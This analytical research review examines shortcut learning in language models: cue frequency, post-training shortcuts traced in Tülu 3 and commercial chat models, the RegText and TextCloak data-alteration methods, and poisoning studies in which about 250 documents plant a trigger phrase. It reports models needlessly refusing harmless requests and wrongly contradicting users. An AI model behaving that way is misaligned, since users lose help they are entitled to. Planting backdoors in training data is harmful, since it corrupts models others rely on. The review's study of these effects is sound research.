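| LTGR | 84.4% | 77.1% | 58.0% |
| LTGR with shuffled scores | 84.2% | 73.7% | 55.3% |
| Product of experts | 82.2% | 77.1% | 58.6% |

LTGR matched product of experts on the difficult sets without losing accuracy on ordinary data. On FEVER, it raised BERT's accuracy from 54.0% to 57.9% on a test set in which each cue word appears with both labels. But more than half of the gain on HANS remained when the scores were shuffled, so much of that gain came simply from softening the labels. On the hard set, shuffled scores hurt performance, which suggests that the scores carry some information about shortcuts. These results don't show that frequency is what matters, because the scores also include the comparison of early and late attributions.

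In a further test, Du and colleagues put a double quotation mark in front of the hypothesis in 10% of the entailment training examples. DistilBERT then predicted entailment for every hard test example with the mark. They took this as evidence that models prefer features from the head of the distribution. But the mark appeared in about 13,000 training texts, almost always with the entailment label, so the test can't separate the effect of the mark's frequency from that of its association with the label.

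### The most common words of all

If frequency alone made a word a good shortcut, models should rely heavily on stop words, very common words such as "and", "of" and "the". Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, using six datasets that each had two equally common labels. They removed everything except the stop words, shuffled them, and fine-tuned BERT on the result. Accuracy ranged from 57.8% on tweets sorted by emotion to 77.3% on Yelp reviews. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, it was 63.1%, compared with 66.9% for the full text.

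Liusie and colleagues regard these correlations as entirely spurious, which is a slight overstatement. The standard stop word list they used includes "no" and "not", which give some information about sentiment even when the words are out of order.

A model that can learn from stop words does not necessarily do so when the rest of the text is available. Liusie and colleagues trained BERT on complete film reviews from IMDB and then tested it on the shuffled stop words of other reviews. It scored only 57.7%, while a network of the same design that started from random weights scored 60.0%.

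They then gave both models complete tweets and checked whether the predictions followed the associations that stop words had in the IMDB reviews. The randomly initialised network's predictions did, while BERT's showed only a mild bias. These results show that an extremely frequent cue can still have little influence on a pretrained model, probably because the other words predict the label much better. Liusie and colleagues didn't compare stop words with rarer words.

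### Unintended lessons in chat models

Developers turn a pretrained model into a chat assistant through post-training, usually by fine-tuning it on example prompts and responses and then applying reinforcement learning. They take the examples from many datasets, built for purposes such as coding, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn to treat accidental features of these datasets as signs of which behaviour to use.

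They built a tool called SURF to find such failures without access to a model's training data. A user describes an unwanted behaviour, such as contradicting a correct statement. SURF then has a language model write about 360 new prompts, each combining up to five short descriptions such as "the query is in Russian". The model under test answers, and another language model scores how badly each answer fails, from 0 to 100. SURF then draws more often on the descriptions behind the worst failures. It repeats this process for up to 20 rounds, typically in 15 parallel runs.

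Murray and colleagues applied SURF to leading commercial models of late 2025. Of 75 prompts found for each behaviour, 52% made Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradict the user, compared with 23% for GPT-5.1 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. For needless refusals, the rate was 100% for GPT-5.1 and several other models but 1% for Opus 4.5. Because SURF searches for prompts that cause failures, these rates don't indicate how often ordinary users would see such failures. When Murray and colleagues rephrased the prompts and sampled many answers, failure rates for most behaviours stayed in the tens of percent, so the failures weren't tied to one exact wording.

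The cue is often hard to identify. Haiku 4.5 denied that 2+5=7 in all 20 attempts when the question was "Is 2+5=7?", and it also always did so for "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and "Is 2+5=7 true?". It never did so for "Isn't 2+5=7?", "Can 2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?". No single word or format explains the pattern, and without access to the training data, nobody outside Anthropic can count how often each phrasing occurred in it.

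The research institute Ai2 published the post-training data for its open model Tülu 3, which makes such counts possible. Murray and colleagues traced the model's failures with a second tool, TURF. A language model first describes each training prompt and each response in ten short phrases, and TURF groups similar prompt descriptions. Given a bad answer, TURF finds the 1,000 descriptions of training responses most similar to the answer's flaw. It then checks which features of the bad answer's prompt were most common in the prompts for those training responses.

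The table lists failures that they traced with TURF or with simpler searches. LaTeX is a notation for typesetting mathematics.

| Cue | Kind of cue | Occurrences in the fine-tuning data | Tülu 3's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal vocabulary such as "elucidate" | Words and style | About 2,000 uses of "elucidate", 85% of them in one coding dataset | Writes code that nobody requested |
| A question about who made an AI model | Topic | 220 prompts about Tülu's identity, out of 940,000 | Sometimes credits Ai2 with other companies' models |
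| "When did X invent Y?" | Sentence pattern | About 250 prompts with a false premise | Denies true inventions |
| "iPhone 13" | Name | Several refusals | Refuses harmless questions about the phone |
| LaTeX | Format | 23% of prompts in a dataset that makes up 6.8% of the data | Invents the output of a mathematics program that it cannot run |
| A mathematics problem in two numbered parts | Format | Over 100,000 examples | Ends by hoping that the answer is correct |

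"iPhone 13" is the closest example in these studies of a rare word becoming a shortcut in real training data. It was rare in the fine-tuning set, although it probably appeared many times in the base model's pretraining data, which ended two years after the phone came out. The responses in the training examples were refusals to give technical details of the phone, and Tülu 3 went on to refuse a range of harmless questions about it. But Murray and colleagues didn't retrain the model without these examples, or report how many other prompts mentioned the phone without a refusal. The case makes it plausible that a few examples can teach a model a shortcut based on a rare word, but it can't show that rare words become shortcuts more readily than common ones.

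Murray and colleagues did retrain models for the invention questions. The original examples ask questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the responses correct the mistake. Tülu 3 also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing false-premise examples or adding similar questions with true premises made the model less likely to reject true facts, while it still rejected over 90% of false claims. Removing the rest of the dataset that taught the model to push back also reduced needless denials, so the shortcut did not depend only on the 250 questions of this form.

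Format cues also affected benchmark scores. Adding LaTeX to math problems without changing their meaning raised Tülu 3's use of the unavailable program by 50% and lowered its accuracy. Murray and colleagues also rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which often call for one-word answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2-7B, which was trained on different data, barely changed.

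Neither reinforcement learning nor greater model size reliably removed these shortcuts. Later training stages strengthened some and weakened others, and all three sizes of Tülu 3 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) showed the effects that Murray and colleagues measured.

### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

The invention questions share a grammatical form, and such forms can become shortcuts even when the words change. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, define a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. In their introductory example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template but is meaningless.

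Shaib and colleagues first created a correlation between sentence templates and kinds of relation, to check that models can learn it. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 sentences linking pairs of names, such as a place and its country or a book and its author. Each kind of relation had its own template. The 13-billion-parameter chat version completed 94% of the pairs correctly with the usual template but only 40% with the template of another relation. When key words were replaced with their opposites in the usual template, accuracy was still 93%. Random words in the same grammatical pattern reduced it to 13%, so the template alone was not enough. The data covered 17 relations, so each template occurred in about 1,300 sentences on average, and the researchers did not vary this number.

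To look for correlations they had not planted, they used FlanV2, which was part of OLMo-2's fine-tuning data. FlanV2 is a collection of older datasets rewritten as instructions with fixed templates. On a tweet sentiment task, they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms. OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with templates they classed as belonging to the task and 48% with the others. GPT-4o's score fell from 69% to 36%, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% with both.

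These gaps are hard to interpret. Shaib and colleagues classed a template as belonging to the task for a given input if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and as foreign otherwise. A model that is merely sensitive to phrasing would show a gap under this rule, regardless of its training data. The samples also look small, since all of Llama-4's scores on the first group of templates are multiples of one sixth. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they couldn't confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2.

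Shaib and colleagues avoid this selection problem in a test on refusals. They put an instruction from a reasoning dataset, in which the model never had to refuse, in front of 1,000 harmful requests. OLMo-2-7B's refusal rate fell from 40% to 2.5%. An instruction from a mathematics dataset instead raised it to 48%, so the effect depends on which template they add, though the two instructions also differ in meaning. In the fine-tuning data, they counted 54 occurrences of the reasoning template and 87 of a template typical of requests that the model should refuse. Both templates were therefore rare, but the researchers did not compare them with more frequent ones.

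### Refusals set off by words and formats

Safety training can teach a model to refuse harmless requests that look like harmful ones. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, studied this in Qwen3-4B and two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. All three models write out their reasoning before answering. The two shortcuts they identified are the chat template (the markers that separate the user's message from the model's response) and sensitive words such as "exploit", which also occur in innocent questions about computer security.

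To measure the first, they removed the template from harmful requests. Across three test sets, the share of these requests that the 7-billion-parameter model defended against after standard fine-tuning fell by 12.8 percentage points. The template has no bearing on whether a request is harmful, so this is a clear case of a format shortcut.

The evidence for a shortcut based on sensitive words is less direct. During reinforcement learning, the gap between requests with and without the template grew for about 40 steps and then narrowed, while needless refusals kept rising until about step 100. Liu and colleagues infer that the model had switched from relying on the template to relying on sensitive words, but a general tendency to refuse more would produce much the same pattern. After about step 100, nearly every answer earned the full reward. Because their method learns by comparing the rewards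 of several answers to the same prompt, the training signal almost vanished, which they compare to gradient starvation.

DeShortcut-Align, the proposed remedy, treats the template and word shortcuts separately. For the template, it also trains the model to give the same safe answer when it cannot attend to the template's markers. For words, it masks each word of a harmful request in turn and measures how much the probability of refusal changes. GPT-4o then writes harmless requests containing the most influential words. The method adds these requests to the training data, paired with helpful answers.

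The table gives the average percentage of harmless requests that each model refused on three test sets.

| Model | Before safety training | Standard fine-tuning | Standard reinforcement learning | DeShortcut-Align, fine-tuning | DeShortcut-Align, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 1.7 | 48.7 | 74.3 | 33.7 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14B | 3.0 | 45.0 | 42.3 | 22.7 | 20.3 |
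| Qwen3-4B | 12.3 | 43.0 | 34.0 | 27.7 | 18.7 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the method also reduced the average effect of removing the template from 12.8 to 3.6 points after fine-tuning. But with the template in place, the method lowered the share of harmful requests that this model defended against, from 90.2% to 86.1% after fine-tuning and from 99.9% to 97.1% after reinforcement learning.

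One comparison suggests that finding the right words matters less than adding harmless requests at all. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model with the added requests but without the template training, needless refusals fell from 48.7% to 28.0%. When they chose the words for those requests at random, the rate still fell to 35.3%, nearly two thirds of the earlier drop. The chat template appears in nearly every conversation a chat model trains on, but they didn't count how often the influential words occurred in the safety data. A word that sets off refusals could be one of the most common in that data or, like "iPhone 13", appear in only a few examples.

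## The RegText experiment: inserting label-linked rare words

RegText deliberately adds shortcuts to training data, whereas those in the last section mostly got there by accident. It inserts words into labelled text so that a model fine-tuned on the altered text does well on that text but poorly on ordinary text. Java and colleagues attribute this effect to low-frequency words, which they claim dominate what a model learns. The inserted words do impair fine-tuning, but the experiment provides little evidence that their rarity is the cause.

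### Making text unlearnable

People who publish reviews or articles online usually can't stop others from training models on them. They can try to make the text "unlearnable" by altering it before release so that a model trained on it fits it well but performs poorly on unaltered text. The alteration should leave the text readable and its labels correct. In a backdoor attack, by contrast, the attacker plants a trigger that causes errors only when it appears.

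Researchers first developed the idea for images, where they can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. Shahid, in *How to Take Back Control of Your Data*, compares the effect to that of a teacher telling students which answer to mark for any question on trigonometry. The students score well on the test without learning any trigonometry. Similarly, when an alteration makes the labels easy to predict, the loss falls quickly, which leaves little gradient for learning anything else.

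Text is harder to alter than images because a word cannot be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. *Make Text Unlearnable* (Li and Liu, 2023) adapts the image method to text by alternating between training a model and searching for word substitutions that lower its loss. For each candidate word, the search subtracts the current word's embedding from the candidate's and multiplies the difference by the gradient of the loss with respect to the current embedding. The result estimates how much the substitution would change the loss, and the search picks the word with the lowest estimate.

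Optimising text in this way requires access to a model and can change the text's meaning. Li and Liu therefore extracted simple patterns from the optimised text and report that text with these patterns was also unlearnable for models they had not used in the search. They say the patterns work for classification and question answering, even if only a small proportion of users add them to what they publish.

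### How RegText works

RegText needs only word counts. The experiment had these steps:

1. Remove stop words and punctuation from the training set, and score every remaining word for its association with a label.
2. Select the words with the highest scores. Java and colleagues used one word per class for IMDb film reviews and for AG News, a set of news articles in four categories. They used ten per class for Polarity, a mixture of ten tasks such as sentiment analysis and detecting toxic comments.
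3. Insert the selected words at random positions in every training text of more than ten words, with at most ten insertions per text. The labels stay the same.
4. Fine-tune a language model on the altered texts.
5. Test it on unaltered texts.

In one example, a negative review of an Elvis film gains the word "boll" twice, including in "Watch boll ELVIS's skin change color throughout the film". A positive review gains "edie" twice. An article about Formula One gets "piston", and one about Chechen rebels gets "karzai".

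The description does not make entirely clear whether each class has its own words. The pseudocode picks words from a single ranked list without using the text's label, but the experimental settings give the number of words "per class". The examples fit the settings, because the two film reviews received different words, and a single word for the whole dataset would have appeared in both. The difference matters because a word inserted into every text regardless of its label could not help a model predict that label.

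The insertion rate is also unclear. Java and colleagues give it as 1% of the words in a text, rounded down. That rule would leave every text under 100 words unchanged, including most news articles. But each of their six before-and-after examples contains two insertions, and the examples are only 21 to 57 words long.

The ROUGE-L scores, which measure the overlap between the original and altered texts, also imply a higher insertion rate. If these scores are the usual average of precision and recall, RegText made the film reviews about 5.5% longer, the news articles 8.6% longer and the Polarity texts 4.1% longer. The intended rate was probably between 5% and 10%, with a lower actual rate in long reviews because of the ten-insertion limit.

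### What the score favours

RegText gives word w the following score for label y:

log₂[p(w, y)ᵏ / (p(w)p(y))] − λ log₂(1 + F)

Here F is the number of times the word occurs, and each p is a share of all the words in the dataset. With k = 1, the first part is ordinary PMI. Java and colleagues set k to 3, which gives PMI³, the variant that favours frequent pairs. The second part penalises frequent words, with λ set to 2. According to Java and colleagues, PMI finds the words that matter for the label, and the penalty removes genuine words such as "good" because they are more common than spurious ones such as "Nolan".

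They don't simplify the formula, but doing so shows that it works differently at these settings. Let q be the share of the word's occurrences that are in texts with label y, N the total number of words in the dataset, and F_y the number of words in texts with that label. Then p(w, y) = qF/N, p(w) = F/N and p(y) = F_y/N, so the score is

log₂[q³F²/(N·F_y)] − 2 log₂(1 + F)

= 3 log₂ q + 2 log₂(F/(1 + F)) − log₂(N·F_y).

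The first term rises with the word's purity. The middle term is always negative, but it gets closer to zero as the word becomes more frequent. The last term is the same for every word scored for a given label, so it does not affect their ranking.

The score therefore favours pure words and slightly penalises the rarest ones. The frequency penalty would reinforce PMI's bias towards rare words, as an earlier section described, but here it only cancels PMI³'s bias towards frequent words. The ranking would favour rare words in general only if λ were greater than k − 1, which is 2 at these settings.

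The table applies the formula to the three words from the invented film reviews and to two other pure words, leaving out the constant and assuming that no review uses a word more than once.

| Word | Occurrences | Share in positive reviews | Purity term | Frequency term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pure, frequent word | 400 | 100% | 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Nolan | 5 | 100% | 0 | −0.53 | −0.53 |
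| excellent | 400 | 85% | −0.70 | −0.01 | −0.71 |
| A word that occurs once | 1 | 100% | 0 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| movie | 6,000 | 51% | −2.91 | 0.00 | −2.91 |

"Nolan" ranks above "excellent" only because it is pure. A pure word with 400 occurrences would rank above both, and "excellent" would rank above any pure word that occurs three times or fewer. A word with thousands of occurrences and 99% purity would outrank a pure word with 50 occurrences. So when RegText selects only one word per class, that word probably occurs dozens or hundreds of times in the original data. It is also unlikely to be pure by chance, because almost no word unrelated to the label is pure if it occurs twenty or more times.

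The selected words are consistent with this, although Java and colleagues don't report their counts. "Boll" is presumably from Uwe Boll, a director whose films critics have widely panned, which makes it the negative counterpart of "Nolan". Hamid Karzai won Afghanistan's presidential election in 2004, around the time of the AG News articles, so "Karzai" probably appeared in many of them. The selection also failed to exclude words that really do indicate the label. For example, "inedible" was inserted into a negative Polarity review, and it is a real sign of a bad opinion, at least in a restaurant review.

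### Effects on fine-tuned models

Java and colleagues fine-tuned six language models from 2024. Each cell in the table gives a model's accuracy on unaltered test data before fine-tuning (zero-shot), after fine-tuning on the original data, and after fine-tuning on the RegText version. The Polarity test data came from 18 tasks not in the training set.

| Model | IMDb | AG News | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
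| Phi-3-medium-Instruct | 93.8 / 96.0 / 88.0 | 79.7 / 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.2 / 65.6 / 56.9 |
| Mistral-v0.3 | 87.5 / 97.0 / 84.0 | 64.0 / 92.0 / 53.0 | 15.4 / 66.1 / 57.9 |
| Mistral-v0.3-Instruct | 94.7 / 97.0 / 74.0 | 82.0 / 90.0 / 72.0 | 49.9 / 65.1 / 57.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9 / 96.7 / 82.0 | 34.5 / 91.0 / 38.0 | 33.4 / 64.7 / 45.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.6 / 97.0 / 87.0 | 39.0 / 80.0 / 44.0 | 58.6 / 65.8 / 51.0 |
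| GPT-4o-mini | 91.6 / 97.8 / 87.5 | 77.9 / 98.0 / 83.5 | 63.7 / 72.1 / 68.0 |

Every model was less accurate after training on the RegText version than after training on the original. Accuracy fell by an average of 13 percentage points on IMDb, 31 on AG News and 10 on Polarity. In half of the 18 cases, fine-tuning on the RegText version left the model below its zero-shot accuracy. The largest such fall was on IMDb, where Mistral-v0.3-Instruct dropped 20.7 points from 94.7%. Llama-3.1-8B still improved on IMDb, but by 9.1 points instead of the 23.8 it gained from the original data.

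All six models reached almost 100% accuracy on the altered IMDb and AG News training data. We would expect a shortcut to produce both this high training accuracy and the low accuracy on unaltered text. But there was no direct test, such as adding "boll" to positive test reviews to see whether the predictions changed.

Even after RegText, accuracy on IMDb was between 74% and 88%, far above the 50% expected from guessing. The models had probably already learned a lot about sentiment during pretraining. This fits gradient starvation, in which a shortcut mainly prevents further learning, although starvation alone would not explain a drop of 20.7 points. A model that relies on "boll" and "edie" may have little basis for a prediction when a test review contains neither.

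Zero-shot accuracy is a poor baseline for some of the models. Mistral-v0.3 scored 15.4% on Polarity before fine-tuning, although most of the tasks offer only two answers. It must often have responded in the wrong format, so much of its 42.5-point gain after RegText may come from learning the expected format.

The conclusion that RegText works better on models already trained to follow instructions also depends on the baseline. Java and colleagues base this on six comparisons between a base model and its instruct version. RegText worked better on the instruct version in four of them when the change in accuracy was measured from zero-shot accuracy. When the baseline was accuracy after fine-tuning on the original data, the instruct version lost more in only one of the six.

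Some of the numbers are also less precise than they look. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 80% after fine-tuning on the original AG News data, but 91% when the data included some articles altered with Li and Liu's substitutions. Those substitutions are meant to impair learning, so the difference probably reflects variation between training runs. For Llama-3.1-8B on Polarity, the main results imply an accuracy of 45.9% after RegText, but the paper's appendix gives 40.9%.

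The comparison with Li and Liu's method, which had almost no effect on IMDb, was unequal. Li and Liu's gradient search is slow, so Java and colleagues applied it to only 500 of 22,500 film reviews, 3,200 of 96,000 news articles and 4,000 of 8,778 Polarity texts, while RegText altered nearly all of the texts. Java and colleagues also didn't test the simple patterns that Li and Liu had extracted to avoid the search.

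### Can a model's developer undo the effect?

Java and colleagues tried several defences on Polarity. Randomly replacing words with synonyms, misspelling them or adding others before fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's gain over zero-shot accuracy from 12.5 to 18.5 points. With the same treatment, the gain on data without RegText's insertions was 29.4 points, so the defence only partly offset their effect.

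Putting correctly labelled examples in the prompt did not help. With four examples, the model scored 58.8% before fine-tuning and 42.4% after training on the RegText data. With eight, the scores were 60.4% and 36.2%. When asked to reason step by step, the model trained on RegText data scored slightly below its zero-shot accuracy, while the model trained on the original data improved by 14.5 points.

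The RegText experiment didn't test the obvious defence of looking for suspicious words and deleting them. A word that appears in all 11,250 positive training reviews and no negative ones has a z-statistic of about 106 on Gardner and colleagues' test, compared with 14 for "excellent" in the invented dataset. An inserted word would therefore be at the top of any list of words ranked by z-statistic.

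Human readers would also notice insertions such as a stray "boll" in the middle of a sentence. Java and colleagues call the insertions imperceptible because automatic measures of similarity and logical consistency stayed high. In the published version of their paper, an automatic grammar checker found errors in 15.9% of cases on IMDb, compared with 4.0% in the preprint.

### What the random-word comparison can show

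The experiment most relevant to the claim about rare words compared the words RegText selects with random words from the dataset's vocabulary, inserted at the same positions. The table shows the change from zero-shot accuracy on Polarity.

| Model | Zero-shot accuracy | Original data | Random words | RegText words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.4 | +31.3 | +20.3 | +12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 58.6 | +7.3 | +2.9 | −7.5 |

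RegText's words were clearly more harmful than random words, but random words also did harm. Compared with fine-tuning on the original data, Llama-3.1-8B lost 18.8 points with RegText's words and 11.1 with random words. The instruct version lost 14.8 points with RegText's words and 4.4 with random words.

Java and colleagues don't say whether each class had its own random words. If all classes shared the same random words, those words carried no information about the label. The comparison would then show that words linked to a label do more harm than unlinked ones, a finding unrelated to word frequency. But a loss of 11 points seems large for noise, so the random words may well have differed between classes.

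In that case, both kinds of word predicted the label almost perfectly after insertion, so the difference must come from the words themselves. It is unlikely that RegText's words did better because they were rarer, since they were probably more frequent in the original data than the random words. Most distinct words in a dataset are rare, so a word picked at random from the vocabulary usually is too, while RegText's score disadvantages rare words.

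A more likely explanation is that RegText's words were already associated with the label. "Inedible" is a negative word, and a pretrained model may already associate "boll" with bad films. Inserting these words would then strengthen an existing association, which should be easier than creating a new one. No experiment tested this either.

### Rare before insertion, common afterwards

An inserted word doesn't stay rare, whatever its original count. If "edie" is added to almost every positive training review, it occurs in about 11,000 of them, compared with five for "Nolan" in the invented dataset.

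Even without any theory about gradients, a word that is uncommon in the original data is still a good choice because few reviews with the opposite label already contain it. In the invented dataset, "movie" appears in 2,940 of the 5,000 negative reviews, so inserting it into every positive review would give it a purity of only 63%. "Nolan" appears in no negative review, so inserting it into every positive one leaves its purity at 100%. Almost any rare word would work equally well. Even if two of the five reviews that originally contained the word were negative, its purity after insertion would be 99.96%.

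Java and colleagues did not run the experiment needed to test whether rarity itself matters, which would insert words with the same purity but different original counts, such as 5, 50 and 500, equally often. They also did not run a separate test that holds purity at 100% and varies how many training texts contain the word after insertion.

The closest the experiment came to testing word frequency was varying the number of different inserted words from 1 to 100. With 100 words, each occurred about a hundredth as often, yet accuracy on Polarity stayed below the zero-shot level. This suggests that a shortcut can be spread over many words, each much less common. But nearly every text still contained an inserted word, and the larger selection also included words with lower scores. Each word probably still occurred dozens of times or more.

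Altering every training text lowered accuracy more than altering 80% to 95% of them, and accuracy also fell as the maximum number of insertions per text rose from 5 to 15. Both results support the simpler view that a shortcut does more harm when it is more frequent.

### Why the gradient argument fails

Java and colleagues base their claim about rare words on information theory. If a word occurs F times among N words, its information content is −log(F/N), so a rare word carries more information than a common one. To measure a word's "learning signal", they sum the gradients with respect to its embedding over all its occurrences and all passes through the data, then take the length of the resulting vector. They hypothesise that this length is proportional to the word's information content.

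Information theory doesn't imply this. Information content measures how surprising a word is, whereas a sentiment classifier's gradient depends on its errors in predicting the label. Two words that each occur five times have the same information content, even if one appears only in positive reviews and the other is split evenly between positive and negative ones.

Java and colleagues then claim that the learning signal approaches zero as the word's frequency approaches infinity. This doesn't follow even if the hypothesis is true. A word that makes up 1% of a dataset has an information content of 6.6 bits, however large the dataset becomes. Its information content reaches zero only if every word in the dataset is the same. In their preprint, they presented the limit as a derived result. In the later version, they describe the proportionality as a hypothesis but keep the limit.

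The claim also conflicts with the gradient calculation for the bag-of-words classifier, where the summed gradient at the start of training was 56 times as large for "excellent" as for "Nolan". A rare, pure word can have the larger sum after enough training, but this is because of its purity.

Their empirical evidence comes from an LSTM that they trained on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. They report that the summed gradients were smaller for more frequent words. Cancellation could explain this, because most very frequent words are almost neutral and so receive opposite gradients from positive and negative texts. For "movie" in the invented dataset, cancellation reduces the initial total from 3,000 to 60. A fair test would compare rare and frequent words of equal purity.

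The grouping of words could also have produced the pattern. The preprint defines an aggregate gradient as the total over a set of words. If the graph shows totals for all words of a given frequency, the groups of rare words could have larger totals just because they contain many more words. An average per word would avoid this problem, but neither version of the paper makes clear whether the graph shows totals or averages.

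Even a sound result for the LSTM might not apply to the main experiments. The LSTM had a hidden layer of only 32 units, and training adjusted its word embeddings. For the open-weight language models, Java and colleagues used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen pretrained weights at lower precision. Since LoRA usually leaves the embeddings frozen, a large gradient with respect to the embedding of "boll" would not change that embedding. RegText reduced accuracy at each LoRA rank they tried, from 8 to 64, but this shows only that the matrices LoRA adds are enough to learn a common inserted word.

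### A comparison on reasoning tasks

A more recent test of RegText produced much weaker results, but on different kinds of task. In *TextCloak*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared RegText with their own method for making text unlearnable. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on six datasets: school science questions, competition mathematics, general knowledge, reading comprehension, programming and medical exam questions. The table gives the average accuracy across the six.

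| Training data | Average accuracy | Loss compared with original data |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 58.3% | 11.1 |
| Original data | 69.4% | – |
| Five random tokens at the start | 67.7% | 1.7 |
| Five random tokens at the end | 66.7% | 2.7 |
| Li and Liu's substitutions | 67.5% | 1.9 |
| RegText | 67.6% | 1.8 |
| TextCloak | 51.7% | 17.7 |

RegText did no more harm than random tokens. Its largest losses were 3.2 points, on mathematics and reading comprehension. On general knowledge and programming, the loss was smaller than the variation between training runs.

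RegText needs labels that many texts share, so this is not a failed replication. In sentiment analysis, thousands of reviews have the label "positive", and one word can stand for all of them. Most mathematics problems have their own answers, so no inserted word could predict the answer across the dataset. If the label were the letter of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, RegText's score would mostly rank chance associations, because questions whose answer is B have little else in common. Zhao and colleagues describe RegText as a method for text classification.

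The result suggests that inserting rare words has little effect when they don't help predict the label. If rare words dominated learning simply because they were rare, we would expect a larger effect.

TextCloak uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to rewrite batches of questions, rather than selecting words by frequency. After each rewrite, it fine-tunes a second model on the new text for one step and measures that model's error on unaltered questions. The rewriting model gets a higher reward when this error is larger, and a penalty if the rewrite changes a question's meaning or sounds unnatural. In one example, the rewriting model added "After locating the other endpoint" to a geometry problem.

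The main comparison favours TextCloak, because the second model was also Qwen3-8B. The ranking was less consistent on other models. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the science questions, TextCloak reduced accuracy from 74.2% to 59.7% and RegText reduced it to 67.6%. Adding five random tokens to the end of each question reduced it further, to 51.2%.

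## How few examples and tokens a shortcut needs

A cue can be small because it appears in only a few training examples or because it takes up only a little of each example that contains it. RegText inserted a handful of words per text but altered nearly every text, so it provides little evidence about cues that appear in only a few examples.

### A few images out of 60,000

The most direct test of how few examples a shortcut needs used image classifiers. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern, either a small mark or random noise covering the whole image, to a chosen number of training images from one class. They used MNIST (60,000 training images of digits), Fashion (60,000 of clothes) and CIFAR10 (50,000 photographs of animals and vehicles).

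After training, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of the chosen class by more than 10 percentage points. With the strongest noise pattern, three training images containing it were enough to significantly increase this count on all three datasets, for both classes they tried. Sometimes a single image had a detectable effect. Small marks generally had less influence than noise. One word in a long review is more like a small mark than the noise pattern, which was rare in the dataset but changed every part of the image.

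It took more examples to cause many errors. When Yang and colleagues added the pattern to test images from other classes, strong patterns lowered accuracy even in networks that had never seen them in training. Accuracy began to fall further when about 10 to 100 training images had the pattern. They reported this as 0.001% to 0.01% of the training data, but 10 to 100 images out of 50,000 or 60,000 is about 0.02% to 0.2%. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed, staying between 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR10, so testing only on ordinary images would not have revealed the problem.

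The researchers also tested features that occur naturally in photographs. The NICO++ dataset labels each photograph by object, such as a bear or an aeroplane, and by setting, such as autumn or water. The researchers removed every training photograph with a particular setting, put back a few that all showed the same kind of object, and fine-tuned a network pretrained on a large general image collection. In five of nine trials, ten such photographs among tens of thousands made the network significantly more likely to mistake other objects in that setting for the chosen one.

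### Why the effect can start so abruptly

Yang and colleagues explain the sensitivity with a linear regression model, in which behaviour changes abruptly once the share of patterned examples rises above zero. A simplified version with one input shows why. The input is a if the pattern is present and 0 if it isn't, plus random noise with variance σ². The labels 1 and −1 are equally common, and a share q of all examples has the pattern, always with the label 1. In the best-fitting model, adding the pattern raises the predicted label by

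Rq / (1 + Rq(1 − q)),

where R = a²/σ² is the strength of the pattern relative to the noise.

If R is 10,000, the increase is 0.09 when one example in 100,000 has the pattern, 0.50 when one in 10,000 does, and 0.91 when one in 1,000 does. For a small q, the increase levels off near 1. As R grows, the steep part of the curve moves closer to zero, until even the smallest share of examples with the pattern produces the full effect. If the model also has genuine features, the pattern can add only what they leave unexplained, so the increase is smaller.

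In a bag-of-words classifier, a word is either present or absent, with no noise, so R is infinite and one review is enough for the full effect. This is the least-squares counterpart of the pure words whose weights grow without limit in logistic regression, and again gradient descent can take a very long time to reach the full effect. A language model also represents words in context, so the internal signal a word produces can vary.

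Yang and colleagues caution that their experiments cover only image classification and may not generalise to other tasks.

### Count and share in language models

The number of examples a language model needs to learn a shortcut seems to depend very little on how much other data it trains on. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 altered documents that linked a rare phrase to meaningless output through the training data. In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

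With 250 altered documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and still wrote normally without it. They did not learn the association from 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If success had depended on this share, the largest model would have needed over 20 times as many documents as the smallest. Souly and colleagues tried only three document counts, so the number required could still differ between models, but by less than a factor of 2.5.

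Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to behave differently after a trigger phrase, success depended mainly on the number of altered examples. Increasing the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

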